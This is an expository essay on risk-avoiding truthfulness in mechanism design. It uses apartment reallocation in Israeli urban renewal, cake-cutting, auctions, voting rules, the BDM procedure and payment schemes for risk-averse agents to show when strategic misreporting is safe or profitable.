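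Under the multiplicative formula, overstating the value of a balcony changes an owner's reported preferences even if every new apartment has one. Suppose two new apartments are worth 3 million and 3.3 million shekels to her. If she inflates the balcony factor by a tenth, their computed values become 3.3 million and 3.63 million, and the gap between them grows from 300,000 to 330,000. This overstates how much she cares about getting the better apartment, so the mechanism may give it to her at a price she wouldn't have chosen. Dana and Noa also no longer make all the same choices, since Dana would pay up to 330,000 to move to the better apartment and Noa only up to 300,000.

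Klein Elmalem and colleagues therefore state that the additive result "does not hold under multiplicative characteristics". They prove this with an example that has two owners and six characteristics. One characteristic, say a balcony, is in owner 1's old home and both new apartments, but not in owner 2's old home. Owner 1 values her old home at 2 and the new apartments at 10 and 18. Owner 2 values the new apartments at 8 and 16. The two possible assignments tie at a total value of 26, and the tie-break gives owner 1 the apartment she values at 18. She pays 4.5 for it, which leaves her with 13.5.

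The true balcony factor is 2. If she reports 3, she keeps the apartment but pays 5.25. If she reports 1.5, she gets the other apartment and 2.875 in cash, worth 12.875 in total. She loses whether she overstates or understates the factor, at least with these reports from owner 2. The proof concludes from this that the mechanism is risk-averse truthful.

That doesn't follow. The instance shows only that one owner has no safe lie about one characteristic in one building. It leaves out her lies about the other five characteristics and all of owner 2's lies. One of the six characteristics is found only in owner 2's old home, as in the garden case, so by Klein Elmalem and colleagues' own result for unique characteristics, owner 2 can safely inflate its value. The mechanism therefore isn't RAT even in this instance.

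The instance also has unusual numbers, with a gap between the new apartments (8) four times the value of the whole old home (2). An appendix to the 2025 version of the paper, headed as partial results, works through the general case of two owners and finds that raising the balcony factor can backfire only if

3 × (gap between the two new apartments) > value of the old home

with both sides in the eyes of the owner who lies. If her old home is worth 2 million, the two new apartments would have to differ by more than 667,000 before she had anything to fear. With the 300,000 gap above, inflating the factor by a tenth gains her between 27,500 and 57,500 shekels, depending on what her neighbour reports. Owners in a real project would more often be in this position than in that of the published instance, so switching to the multiplicative formula doesn't by itself fix the balcony problem. It makes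 Dana and Noa distinguishable, but the mechanism still pays Dana enough for her old home that Noa can safely pretend to be her.

### Reporting before anyone has seen the plans

All these safe lies require the owner to know what the new building will contain. Klein Elmalem and colleagues point out that the mechanism can collect values before the building exists, when owners may not know this. They therefore change the definition so that a lie is safe only if it never leaves the owner worse off, whatever the others report and whatever characteristics the new apartments turn out to have.

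Hartman and colleagues picture the original definition as a table, with a row for each report an agent could make and a column for each combination of reports by the others. A safe lie has to do at least as well as the truth in every column. When the building is uncertain, each combination of reports needs a separate column for every building the architect might draw, so a lie that was safe in the smaller table may do worse than the truth in one of the new columns.

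Klein Elmalem and colleagues prove that the Minimum Disproportionality mechanism is RAT under either formula when there are two or more owners and the characteristics of all the new apartments are unknown. Under these conditions, every lie backfires in at least one case. Their published abstract, from a conference in May 2026, mentions "conditions under which" their algorithm is risk-averse truthful, and this is the main such result.

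The proof takes an arbitrary lie and constructs a building and a set of neighbours for which it backfires. Suppose owner 1 overstates the values of some characteristics and understates those of others. The old apartments don't affect the assignment, so the proof can assume the arrangement of them that suits her best. Her old apartment has every characteristic she overstated and none she understated, and the reverse is true of her neighbours' old apartments. If the lie can hurt her even then, it can hurt her under any less favourable arrangement.

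Suppose the new building has one odd apartment, with every characteristic whose value owner 1 raised in her report and none whose value she lowered. The other new apartments are all alike, with every characteristic she lowered and none she raised. Let D1 be the amount, possibly negative, by which she truly values the odd apartment above one of the others. If her raises and cuts add up to L, the gap in her report under the additive formula is D1 + L.

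Finally, suppose that her neighbours all have the same valuations, and that they value the odd apartment above the others by D2, where

D1 < D2 < D1 + L

If owner 1 is honest, a neighbour gets the odd apartment, because the neighbours want it more than she does. If she lies, she seems to want it more than they do, and she gets it.

What she pays can be worked out from the payment formula. The part that depends on her own reports is

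((n − 1)/n)² × [(her old apartment − average of the others' old apartments) − (her new apartment − average of the others' new apartments)]

The lie raises the first difference by L, as she intended. But she now holds the odd apartment, and the lie also raises the second difference by L. The two effects cancel, so she pays what she would have paid if she had told the truth and the mechanism had given her the odd apartment by mistake.

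That mistake reduces the total value of the assignment by D2 − D1, because the apartment went to someone who wanted it less. The payments spread this loss equally over all n owners, so owner 1 ends up worse off than if she had been honest by

(D2 − D1)/n

Since D2 is greater than D1, this is always a loss. Her neighbours each lose the same amount.

Under the multiplicative formula the cancellation isn't exact, because a higher factor adds more to the value of an expensive apartment than to that of a cheap one. If the odd apartment is worth more to her than her old home, as one would hope after a rebuilding, a lie that raises a factor inflates the odd apartment's value by more than her old home's, and she loses more than (D2 − D1)/n.

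The lie about natural light shows what difference the plans make. With the original plans, owner 1 could gain 12.5 by reporting 0 instead of 50, whatever owner 2 did. Now suppose that she must report before the plans exist, that the architect then draws two apartments with parking, only one of which has natural light, and that owner 2 values light at only 20. The odd apartment is the dark one. Owner 1 truly values it at 50 less than the light one, and owner 2 at 20 less, so D1 is −50 and D2 is −20.

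If she is honest, she gets the light apartment, worth 190 to her, and pays 35, which leaves her with 155. If she reports 0 for light, she gets the dark one, worth 140, and neither owner pays anything. The false report leaves her 15 worse off, which is (−20 + 50)/2.

A single such column in the table is enough for the proof, however unlikely it may be.

### What owners can foresee

By the time an owner is ready to sign, she has usually learned a good deal about the apartment she will get, even though it hasn't been built. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New regulations demand full transparency in urban renewal*, Israeli regulations published in 2022 require developers to hold meetings with the owners and present detailed proposals before any transaction. To satisfy the conditions of the proof, someone would have to collect the forms before the developer's first presentation. Owners would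 then have to answer questions about characteristics when they had little idea which ones mattered, and might reasonably refuse to be bound by their answers.

Even an early deadline doesn't keep owners as ignorant as the proof requires, because an owner can exploit a single fact about the building without knowing the rest. She knows without seeing the floor plans that a new tower will have a lift that every apartment can use. The revised paper's list of 19 characteristics, which Klein Elmalem and colleagues also used to survey apartment owners, includes a lift, accessibility and whether the apartment has been renovated.

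Renovation is a good test case because some flats in an old block have new kitchens and bathrooms and others don't, while in the new building either all the apartments count as renovated or none do. A lie about the value of renovation could hurt the owner only in a building with exactly one renovated apartment, which nobody will build. So an owner who has just redone her kitchen can safely inflate the value of renovation under the additive formula before seeing any plans. The proposition doesn't rule this out, because it assumes she worries about every conceivable combination of characteristics, including unrealistic ones. If a lie counted as safe whenever it couldn't hurt her in any building that someone might actually build, some lies would be safe again.

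Whoever runs the mechanism could delete such characteristics from the form. The owner could then no longer lie about them, but she would also get no compensation for her kitchen unless an appraiser put a common price on it.

The method therefore works best for characteristics that only some of the new apartments will have, and that nobody can yet match to particular apartments. In most projects, these include a high floor, a view, a garden and the direction an apartment faces.

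### Values that don't come apart

Both formulas assume that an owner gives each characteristic one value, the same in every apartment, but many people don't. An owner might like being high up but hate stairs. For her, a high floor adds 60 to an apartment's value in a building with a lift and subtracts 60 in her old block, which has no lift.

The form has one space for a high floor. If she writes 60, the formula treats her daily climb as an advantage and compensates her for losing it. If she writes −60, the formula values her old home correctly but steers her towards a low apartment in the new building, which she doesn't want. Neither answer is quite a lie, but no single number is true for both buildings. The proposition compares false reports with the true one, so it doesn't cover an owner who has no true report to give.

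Splitting the characteristic into "high floor with a lift" and "high floor without a lift" would let her describe her old home accurately, but it would also let her misreport safely. Only old apartments can be on a high floor without a lift, so writing 0 for that characteristic instead of −60 would increase her payment without affecting which new apartment she got.

The same tension affects how finely the form describes each characteristic. Klein Elmalem and colleagues treat every characteristic as something an apartment either has or lacks. They say they do this for simplicity, and that rebuilding projects commonly use coarse categories such as "high floor". If a high floor means anything above the fifth, the sixth floor and the twentieth count the same, and an owner who would pay a lot to move from one to the other can't report that. A separate entry for each floor would let her report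 it, but some of those entries might then match a single old flat and no new one.

### Who writes the list

The model takes the list of characteristics as fixed before anyone reports. In a real building somebody has to write the list, and the owners have an interest in what it includes. The homeowner who complained in court that her old flat had a square shape and no adjacent neighbours would want both on the list. If no new apartment had either, she could then claim whatever she liked for them. Her neighbours would want them left off. If they were, she would get nothing for two things she had really lost. A mechanism that is RAT for a given list may therefore still leave owners fighting over what goes on it.

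An outside appraiser could write a standard list of characteristics for all projects, so that the owners of a building would not choose what goes on it. But the list would also fix in advance which kinds of loss can count. It could record that Ruth prefers her old flat to Amir's because it has a balcony, but not that she prefers it because her mother lives across the landing. Adding an item for that would bring back the opportunity to lie that the list was meant to remove.

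## How much protection "no safe manipulation" gives

Klein Elmalem and colleagues prove that every lie could backfire if the owners agree on a list of characteristics and fill in the form before anyone has drawn the building. Even then, an owner may do better by lying, because the chance of a lie backfiring and the amount the owner would lose can both be small. The paper doesn't calculate either, but both follow from its payment formula.

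### A lie that pays on average

Suppose two owners will move into new apartments a1 and a2. Only owner 1's old home and a1 have a balcony. Owner 1 values a1 at 100 more than a2. Owner 2 values a1 at D2 more than a2, but owner 1 doesn't know D2. Owner 1 overstates the value of a balcony by d, which adds d to the computed values of her old home and of a1.

| If D2 is | An honest report gives a1 to | The lie gives a1 to | Owner 1 |
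|---|---|---|---|
| below 100 | owner 1 | owner 1 | gains nothing |
| between 100 and 100 + d | owner 2 | owner 1 | loses (D2 − 100)/2 |
| above 100 + d | owner 2 | owner 2 | gains d/2 |

The lie raises owner 1's payment by d/4 by inflating the value of her old home. It raises the payment by another d/4 if owner 2 gets a1, and lowers it by d/4 if owner 1 does. The loss in the middle row is the one in Klein Elmalem and colleagues' proof, where the apartment goes to the owner who wants it less.

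Now suppose owner 1 thinks that D2 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300. If d is at most 200, she has a chance of (200 − d)/300 of gaining d/2, and a chance of d/300 of a loss that averages d/4. Her expected gain is therefore

(100d − 0.75d²)/300

Her expected gain is positive for any overstatement below 133 and greatest, at about 11, when she overstates by about 67. She then has a 44 per cent chance of gaining 33, a 33 per cent chance of no change and a 22 per cent chance of a loss, which averages 17 and never exceeds 33.

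Someone who dislikes risk could choose a smaller lie. If she overstates by 1, she has a 66 per cent chance of gaining 0.5 and a 1 in 300 chance of losing at most 0.5. Halving a small lie roughly halves the expected gain but quarters the expected loss, because the loss becomes half as large and half as likely. So anyone who would risk a loss for a large enough gain will find some small overstatement worth making. This includes the standard risk-averse agent in economics, because a concave utility of money is nearly linear over small sums.

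The next table shows the best overstatement for owners who need different amounts of gain to make up for each unit of loss.

| Gain that makes up for a loss of 1 | Best overstatement | Chance of a loss | Largest possible loss | Average gain in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 22% | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 5.6% | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.7% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The exact beliefs affect these numbers but not the conclusion, which only requires owner 1 to think that owner 2 might want a1 more than she does. Whatever she believes about him, the chance that D2 lies between 100 and 100 + d shrinks towards zero as d shrinks. The best overstatement for the agent in the definition of risk-avoiding truthfulness (RAT) is zero only because, for that agent, no gain makes up for any loss.

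### Larger buildings

Having more neighbours makes the lie more attractive. Suppose there are n owners and only one old flat and one new apartment have a balcony. If the owner of that old flat overstates the balcony's value by d, she gains d(n − 1)/n when a neighbour still gets the new balcony. If the lie wins her the new balcony by mistake, she loses less than d/n, because the mechanism spreads the waste over all the owners. With ten owners, she can gain 90 for every 100 she adds and lose less than 10. With 37, as in the Ramat Gan project, she can gain 97 and lose less than 3. She would then expect to lose by lying only if she thought the mistake was more than 36 times as likely as the gain.

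This is the configuration that Klein Elmalem and colleagues use in their proof, where a single odd apartment has every characteristic that the liar overstated. New buildings tend to have more balconies than old ones, and this removes the remaining risk. Suppose that h of the old flats and k of the new apartments have one. An owner whose old flat has a balcony overstates its value by d, under the additive formula, and three things happen:

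- The reported gap between her old flat and the average of her neighbours' widens by d(n − h)/(n − 1), which raises her payment.
- If she gets a new apartment with a balcony, the gap between it and the average of her neighbours' widens by d(n − k)/(n − 1), which lowers her payment. Since the formula multiplies the difference between the two gaps by ((n − 1)/n)², she is left with d(n − 1)(k − h)/n² more than before.
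- If the lie changed the assignment, she also bears 1/n of the waste, which is at most d.

So if she gets a balcony, her gain is at least

d(n − 1)(k − h)/n² − d/n

If she doesn't get one, the lie hasn't changed the assignment and her payment rises. The expression is never negative when k is at least h + 2, so an owner with an old balcony can safely overstate its value whenever the new apartments with balconies outnumber the old flats with balconies by two or more, whatever her neighbours report. The table shows the worst that can happen to her if she is the only one of ten owners with an old balcony.

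| New apartments with a balcony | Worst result for every 100 she overstates |
|---|---|
| 1 | loses 10 |
| 2 | loses 1 |
| 3 | gains 8 |
| 6 | gains 35 |

To lie safely, an owner needs to know only roughly how many apartments will have balconies, not which ones. The same holds for covered parking, storage rooms and high floors. Klein Elmalem and colleagues' result still holds, because it allows for a building with a single balcony. But an owner who knows that the developer has promised balconies to most people can rule that building out and lie safely without having seen a plan.

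### Honesty as the default

The agent in the definition of RAT lies only if lying can't leave her worse off than telling the truth. This resembles a theory of choice that the economist Truman Bewley proposed in the 1980s for people who can't attach a single probability to each outcome. Bewley's decision maker considers a set of possible probabilities and leaves the status quo only for something that is better under all of them, a tendency he called inertia. The RAT agent behaves similarly if the status quo is honesty and the set contains every possible belief about the others.

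Both assumptions matter. Suppose a lawyer handed out forms that overstated the value of an old balcony by 67, and owner 1 treated the overstated value as her starting point. If D2 were above 167, correcting it would cost her 33. If she never accepts a possible loss, she would therefore leave it alone, for the same reason that an agent who starts from the truth doesn't lie.

Bewley's set of beliefs can also be narrow. If owner 1 were sure that D2 wasn't between 100 and 110, she could add 10 to the value of her balcony without risk, even if she knew nothing else about owner 2. Bu and colleagues consider only an agent who has no information about the others or, in the ordinary definition of truthfulness, one who acts as if she knew everything.

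Some other kinds of cautious agent would lie too. Suppose owner 1 wants to minimise her greatest possible regret. If she is honest and D2 turns out to be 300, overstating by just under 200 would have earned her almost 100. If she overstates by 67, her greatest possible regret is only 67, so she would lie.

### Why cake-cutters settled for less than truthfulness

Bu and colleagues proved that no deterministic way of cutting a cake is both truthful and fair, settling a question that Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia had raised about a decade earlier. They construct six cakes for two agents and show that if a truthful and fair rule existed, its results for the first five would force it to give someone less than half of the sixth. The result still holds if the rule may throw cake away, or if it only has to guarantee 98 per cent of a fair share.

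Before proposing RAT, Bu and colleagues considered and rejected two more familiar ways to weaken truthfulness. The first is to allow lies that bring only a small gain, but agents would still tell those lies, with results that are hard to predict. The second is to require only that honesty be an equilibrium, so that no agent gains by lying while the others are honest. They prove that this is no weaker than truthfulness if it has to hold for all possible valuations. If an agent has a profitable lie against some set of reports, those reports could be the others' honest valuations, and the agent would then gain by lying while the others are honest.

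That left the agent's ignorance of the others, which is what keeps the cutter honest in "I cut, you choose".

The new standard excludes a classic procedure, Dubins and Spanier's moving-knife method. Each agent marks the point where the piece to the left is worth 1/n of the cake to them. Whoever has the leftmost mark takes that piece, and the others mark the remaining cake in the same way. Suppose three agents share a cake, and one of them values every part of it equally. If she overstates her value for the first sixth and understates her value for the second sixth by the same amount, her first mark stays at one third. But if someone else takes the first ninth, her next mark moves from 4/9 to 1/2, so she gets 39 per cent of the cake instead of 33. Bu and colleagues prove that this lie never leaves her worse off.

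They also define a stricter version, under which a lie must put the liar at risk of getting less than a fair share, not just less than she would have got by being honest. This deters people who would risk lying if they were sure of still getting their fair share. But the stricter version doesn't specify how likely the bad result has to be.

### Counting the reports a liar needs

In practice, agents often know something about one another, so Hartman and colleagues count how many other agents' reports an agent would have to know to lie safely and profitably. This count, the RAT-degree, is 0 if the agent needs to know none of them and n, the number of agents, if the mechanism is truthful.

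A small change to an auction can raise its degree. A first-price auction has degree 0, because bidding below one's value is safe. When the winner instead pays 10 per cent less than her bid, a bidder who values a painting at 100 and bids 100 makes a profit of 10 if she wins. If she bids 95 and a rival bids 97, she loses that profit, so bidding low is no longer safe. Bidding high isn't safe either, since she may pay more for a painting she would have won anyway.

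The discount raises the degree only to 1. If she knows that one rival is bidding 105, she would lose with an honest bid of 100. She can bid 108 instead and pay 97.2 if she wins, so no one else's bid can leave her worse off than if she had bid honestly.

Hartman and colleagues also analyse an auction in which the winner pays a weighted average of the highest and second-highest bids. This auction has degree n − 1, the highest possible for a mechanism that isn't truthful. If a bidder bids below her value without knowing every rival's bid, a rival whose bid she doesn't know might bid just above hers and win a painting she could have bought at a profit.

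A high degree doesn't stop a bidder from bidding below her value if she is willing to take a risk. Suppose she values the painting at 100 and faces two rivals, whose bids she thinks are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100.

| Auction with three bidders | RAT-degree | Expected profit if honest | Best bid | Expected profit from best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0 | 0 | 67 | 14.8 |
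| First-price with 10% discount | 1 | 10 | 74 | 18.3 |
| Equal average of first and second price | 2 | 16.7 | 80 | 21.3 |
| Second-price | 3 | 33.3 | 100 | 33.3 |

In this table the best bid rises with the degree, but that depends on the size of the discount and the weights in the average. If the average gives 99 per cent of the weight to the first price, her best bid is 66.9, almost the same as in a first-price auction, although the degree is still 2. Hartman and colleagues suggest that an average close to the first price might earn a seller about as much as a first-price auction while having better strategic properties, and they would like this tested. But bidders who weigh up probabilities would see little difference between the two auctions.

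The mechanism that gives free goods to whoever reports the highest value also has degree 0. With three or more goods, scaling each agent's reports to the same total raises the degree only to 1, because an agent who knows one rival's reports can still manipulate safely. If that rival reports nothing for the parking space and slightly more than her true value for every other good, she cannot win the other goods by reporting truthfully. She therefore risks nothing by putting her whole total on the parking space, which may let her outbid the remaining agents for it.

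Owners in the same block may also know one another's tastes. Suppose that two owners fill in the form before the building exists, and only owner 1's old home has a view. She knows that owner 2 values a view at 50 more than she does and values everything else the same. If only one new apartment has a view, he will get it. She can overstate the value of a view by up to 50 without changing who gets that apartment, and her payment rises whatever the architect designs. So with two owners, the RAT-degree of Klein Elmalem and colleagues' mechanism is 1 under the additive formula, even in the conditions most favourable to it.

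### Scrambling the result

A mechanism can also reach a high degree by making the consequences of a report hard to foresee. Bu and colleagues describe a simple rule that cuts a cake wherever anyone's valuation changes, divides each segment into n equal pieces and gives each agent one piece, always in the same order from left to right. The agent who always gets the leftmost piece can safely conceal a point where her valuation drops. This merges two segments into one and gives her more of the part she prefers. To prevent this, they rotate the order from one segment to the next, so an agent who doesn't know how many cuts the others' reports will create can't tell which piece she will get. Hartman and colleagues show that this raises the degree from 0 to n − 1.

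Hartman and colleagues go further with a mechanism for indivisible goods. It treats the digits of the highest reported value as a code that selects one agent to favour and another to disfavour. Depending on what the others report, one agent's lie can change the result in any way, so it might turn the liar from the favoured agent into the disfavoured one. The mechanism has degree n − 1 and guarantees that nobody envies anyone else by more than one good. But the proof needs only one set of reports under which the lie goes wrong, so the mechanism doesn't ensure that lying leaves an agent worse off on average.

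Randomness would make the standard even easier to meet. Hartman and colleagues consider a voting rule that usually counts votes in the ordinary way but, with some small probability, elects the favourite of a randomly picked voter. Any tactical vote then carries some risk, because the voter might be the one picked. The rule would therefore have no safe manipulation, even if the probability were one in a million, though a voter whose favourite has no chance in the ordinary count would hardly worry about so small a risk. Hartman and colleagues don't recommend the rule for important elections because they doubt that voters would accept randomness there.

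### How far voting rules can go

The degree of common voting rules grows with the number of voters, up to about half that number. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins, a voter needs to know about half of the other votes before a tactical vote can be safe. If voters instead vote against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins, the degree falls to about the number of voters divided by the number of candidates, because a voter needs to know fewer votes to be sure that someone can't win. For deferred acceptance, which is used to match students with universities and for similar pairings, the degree is between 1 and 3 however many people take part.

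Yoshimura (2026) proved, in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, that a rule asking each voter only for a favourite has a RAT-degree of at most n/2, rounded up, if it treats all voters alike, always chooses a unanimous favourite and never drops a winner because another voter switches to it. In a committee of nine using such a rule, there is some situation in which a member who has learned five colleagues' votes can safely lie.

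With an odd number of voters, two familiar rules reach this limit. One arranges the options in a line and picks the median vote, and the other decides each item separately by majority. For rules that adopt an item when at least q of n voters want it, Yoshimura gives the exact degree as the smaller of q and n − q + 1. In the committee of nine, the degree is 5 if adoption requires five votes, 4 if it requires six and 1 if it requires unanimity.

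The low figure for unanimity is surprising, because such a rule offers few chances to manipulate. Suppose a club will move its Monday meeting only if every member names the same new day, and one member prefers Friday, then Thursday, then Monday. If she knows nothing about the other votes, naming Thursday is risky, because everyone else might have named Friday. Once she learns that one colleague has named Thursday, Friday can't win, so she can switch to Thursday at no risk, and the meeting will move to Thursday if everyone else has named it too. Yet a unanimity rule like this is still the hardest of its kind to manipulate by an older measure, which counts the situations in which someone could gain by lying, if there are more voters than options.

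Without the third condition, the limit no longer holds. Yoshimura's rule numbers three options 0, 1 and 2. Unless the vote is unanimous, it adds up the votes, divides by three and picks the option matching the remainder. The rule would be a poor way to run an election, but with at least four voters it has degree n − 1, because any lie could lead to a worse result if even one vote is unknown.

### Other tests of honesty

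RAT is one of several attempts to weaken truthfulness. They differ in the lies that they expect people to tell.

The weakest of these tests, by Brams, Jones and Klamler, counts only lies that are certain to do better than the truth. Bu and colleagues call it maximin strategy-proofness and show that every proportional cake-cutting rule passes it. If all the other agents have the same valuations as the liar and report them honestly, a proportional rule must give each of them at least a fair share. That leaves the liar with no more than a fair share, which honesty would have guaranteed her.

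The Minimum Disproportionality mechanism fails even this test if it asks owners directly what their old homes are worth, because an owner then gains by overstating that value, whatever the others report. The argument about cakes doesn't apply, because an owner's exaggeration can make it impossible to give every owner a fair share by the reported values, and the mechanism then divides the shortfall equally.

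Troyan and Morrill proposed another test, called non-obvious manipulability, for people who find it hard to think through every case. They assume that such a person compares only the best result of a lie with the best result of honesty, and the worst with the worst. A lie is obvious if it does better in either comparison.

An obvious lie need not be safe. Owner 1's overstatement of 67 is an example if each owner prefers their own old home to the other's by the same amount. If she is honest, her new apartment and payment are worth between 50 and 100 more to her than a2 alone, depending on D2. If she lies, they are worth between 33 and 133 more. The lie is obvious because its best result is better than if she were honest, but it isn't safe because its worst result is worse.

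A safe lie need not be obvious either. Reporting the maximum for free goods doesn't improve an agent's best result, which is winning everything because nobody else wants it. It usually doesn't improve the worst result either, which is winning nothing because everyone else has also reported the maximum and the tie-breaking rule favours them.

| Lie | Always better than the truth | Never worse and sometimes better | Better best or worst result |
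|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating the value of one's old home when asked directly | yes | yes | yes |
| Reporting the maximum for free goods | no | yes | usually not |
| Bidding low in a first-price auction | no | yes | yes |
| Overstating the value of a balcony by 67 in the two-owner case | no | no | yes |

Bu and colleagues also found whole mechanisms that are either RAT or non-obviously manipulable, but not both. The moving-knife method is non-obviously manipulable but not RAT, while the rotating division of a cake is RAT but obviously manipulable, because an honest agent always gets exactly 1/n of the cake by her own valuation and a liar might get more or less.

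A mechanism satisfies Fernandez's regret-free truth-telling if no agent, after seeing the result, realises that some lie could not have hurt her and might have helped. The first-price auction with a 10 per cent discount is RAT but fails this test. A bidder who values the painting at 100, bids 100 and loses knows that somebody bid at least that much. She can then see that a bid of 108 would have cost her nothing if it had lost and earned her 2.8 if it had won. Anyone who took part in such auctions regularly would notice this.

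### When no risk can be created

RAT is a weak requirement in many settings, but in some it is still too strong. In *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio (2026) study how to divide people into groups without payments so that total utility is high, when each person cares about who else is in their group. They prove that if people can dislike one another, no RAT mechanism can guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the highest possible total.

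The proof needs only two people, who might share an office. Omer values sharing at −0.1, Tal values it somewhere between −1 and 1, and both value working apart at 0. To guarantee some fraction of the best total, a mechanism must put them together whenever their reported values sum to more than 0, because working apart gives a total of 0. If Omer is honest, he has to share whenever Tal reports more than 0.1. He can avoid sharing by reporting −1, even if Tal is keen. This lie can't hurt him, because he never wants to share.

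The choice of standard matters a great deal. If people may report any number, Ferraioli and colleagues prove that every mechanism that maximises the total is non-obviously manipulable. Whatever Omer reports, Tal might report something larger, so both results remain possible and Omer's best and worst cases don't change. If reports must lie between −1 and 1, whether such a mechanism passes depends on how it breaks ties, but at least one does.

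If Omer considered only the extremes, he would therefore answer honestly. But if he also considered Tal reporting 0.5, he would see that reporting −1 gets him his own office.

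## Prices that make truth best for risk-averse agents

A mechanism can also remove the reward for lying instead of making lies risky. An agent's report then decides whether she trades, but not the price she trades at.

### A price the agent cannot move

In the second-price auction, a bidder values a painting at 100. Bidding 120 instead of 100 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid lies between 100 and 120, and then she wins and pays more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding 80 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid lies between 80 and 100, and then she misses a painting she could have bought at a profit.

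In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a version without rivals, now called the BDM procedure. Suppose Lena would sell her bicycle for 300 or more. She states the lowest price she would accept, and the procedure draws an offer between 0 and 600, with every amount equally likely. If the offer is at least her stated price, she sells the bicycle for the amount offered; otherwise she keeps it. She wonders whether to state 400.

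| Offer drawn | She states 300 | She states 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Keeps the bicycle | Keeps the bicycle |
| 350 | Sells for 350, a gain of 50 | Keeps the bicycle |
| 500 | Sells for 500, a gain of 200 | Sells for 500, a gain of 200 |

Stating 400 never gets her a better price and makes her refuse offers between 300 and 400. Those offers come up one time in six and would have gained her an average of 50, so the lie costs her about 8 on average.

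The honest statement does at least as well in every row, so it doesn't matter how likely Lena thinks each row is or how much she dislikes risk, as long as she prefers more money to less. This makes BDM truthful, which is a stronger property than risk-avoiding truthful (RAT).

But small lies cost very little. Overstating by d costs d²/1,200 on average, so Lena loses about 0.08 units by stating 310 instead of 300. This may be one reason laboratory subjects often misreport under BDM.

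### When the item is a gamble

Suppose the item for sale is a ticket that pays 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Its certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the owner likes as much as the ticket. If she maximises expected utility, BDM still gives her a reason to state this sum, however risk-averse she is, because whether she prefers a given offer to the ticket doesn't depend on the other possible offers.

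Not everyone chooses this way. Suppose Mira treats a chance p of getting at least some amount as if it were p². A one-in-two chance of 100 is then worth 25 to her, so she would rather have 30 for certain. If BDM offers her either 30 or 90, with equal chances, she ought to state 25 and accept whichever comes up.

| Mira states | She gets | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 or 90, with equal chances | 30 + 60 × (1/2)² = 45 |
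| 35 | 90 half the time, otherwise the ticket | 90 × (3/4)² + 10 × (1/4)² = 51.25 |

Mira does better by overstating. She likes the 30 because it is certain, but the procedure gives her no certain outcome. If the offer could be anything from 0 to 100, she would do best to state about 38.

Karni and Safra proved in 1987 that BDM is sure to reveal the certainty equivalents of lotteries only if people's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. This is the assumption in expected utility theory that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one a person prefers. Their result could explain preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Mira does this when she chooses a sure 30 over a ticket she prices at 38.

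An apartment in a tower that nobody has built yet is more like the ticket than the bicycle.

### Paying an appraiser whom nobody can check

Segal-Halevi, Alkoby and colleagues (2019), in *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent*, apply the same idea to an owner who doesn't know what her own property is worth. Suppose she has a used car and a dealer could value it by spending $200 on an inspection. She couldn't tell a real valuation from an invented one, so a fee would give him no reason to inspect the car. Their solution is to sell him the car, but only very rarely:

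1. The owner secretly draws a price.
2. The dealer reports what the car is worth.
3. If his report is at least the price, he buys the car at that price. Otherwise nothing happens.

In one example, a car is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $80,000. The price has a 2 per cent chance of being $40,000, the car's average value, and a tiny chance of being any amount in that range. Otherwise, it is too high for a sale.

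A dealer who skips the inspection gains nothing on average by buying an average car at $40,000. If he inspects it, he can buy only when it is worth more than that. He then buys half the time, at an average profit of $20,000, so the inspection is worth $10,000 to him if the price is $40,000. That price comes up 2 per cent of the time, so before he knows the price, the inspection is worth $200, which is what it costs. If the probability were slightly higher, inspecting would be worthwhile. The dealer's expected profit is the owner's expected loss, so she gets the valuation for barely more than the inspection costs.

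Segal-Halevi and colleagues prove that a price rule of this form exists if and only if

c < E[max(0, v − E[v])]

where c is the cost of the inspection, v is the value of the object and E is the average over what the dealer believes beforehand. For the car, the right-hand side is $10,000. They conjecture that no other kind of mechanism could do better.

The tiny chance of a different price gives the dealer a reason to report precisely. Suppose he finds that the car is worth $70,000 and reports $50,000. Both figures are above $40,000, so the 2 per cent draw leads to the same sale. He loses only if the other draw gives a price between $50,000 and $70,000. If the chance of that draw is one in a thousand, the lie costs him $2.50 on average.

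Once the dealer has inspected the car, he is in the same position as a bidder in a second-price auction, and Segal-Halevi and colleagues show that honesty is still best for him if he is risk-averse. But a cautious dealer might prefer to guess the car's value rather than spend $200 on an inspection for a 1 per cent chance of a profit averaging $20,000. They leave this problem open, but note that if the object can be divided, the owner could sell 2 per cent of it for certain instead of all of it with a 2 per cent chance. The dealer would still risk finding that the share wasn't worth buying.

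They also describe a version with no secret price, so that no one can leak it. In the simplest case, a dealer who reports b buys the car with probability b/80,000 and pays half of b if he buys it. If the car is worth $30,000 to him and he cares only about his average profit, he does best to report $30,000. The two versions are equivalent for such a dealer, but not for one who dislikes risk. If the car is worth the same to him but his utility is the square root of his profit, he does best to report $40,000, because he accepts a smaller profit for a better chance of buying.

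### Insuring the agent against the mechanism

This mechanism is truthful in expectation, meaning that honesty gives the highest average payoff whatever the others report. Dughmi and Peres (2018) prove in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* that any mechanism with this property can be made truthful for risk-averse agents by changing only the payments.

They imagine a bank that takes over the agent's risk. Whenever the agent's profit is below its average, the bank pays her the difference, and whenever it is above average, she pays the bank. The mechanism can play the part of the bank by charging

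payment = reported value of what the agent gets − average profit implied by the report

If the dealer who values the car at $30,000 is honest, he has a 37.5 per cent chance of buying it for $15,000, so his average profit is $5,625. After the conversion, he pays $24,375 if he gets the car and receives $5,625 if he doesn't. If he reports $40,000, the mechanism calculates an average profit of $10,000, so he pays $30,000 if he gets the car and receives $10,000 if he doesn't.

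| Report | Chance of getting the car | Profit if he gets it | Profit if he doesn't | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (the truth) | 37.5% | $5,625 | $5,625 | $5,625 |
| $40,000 | 50% | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

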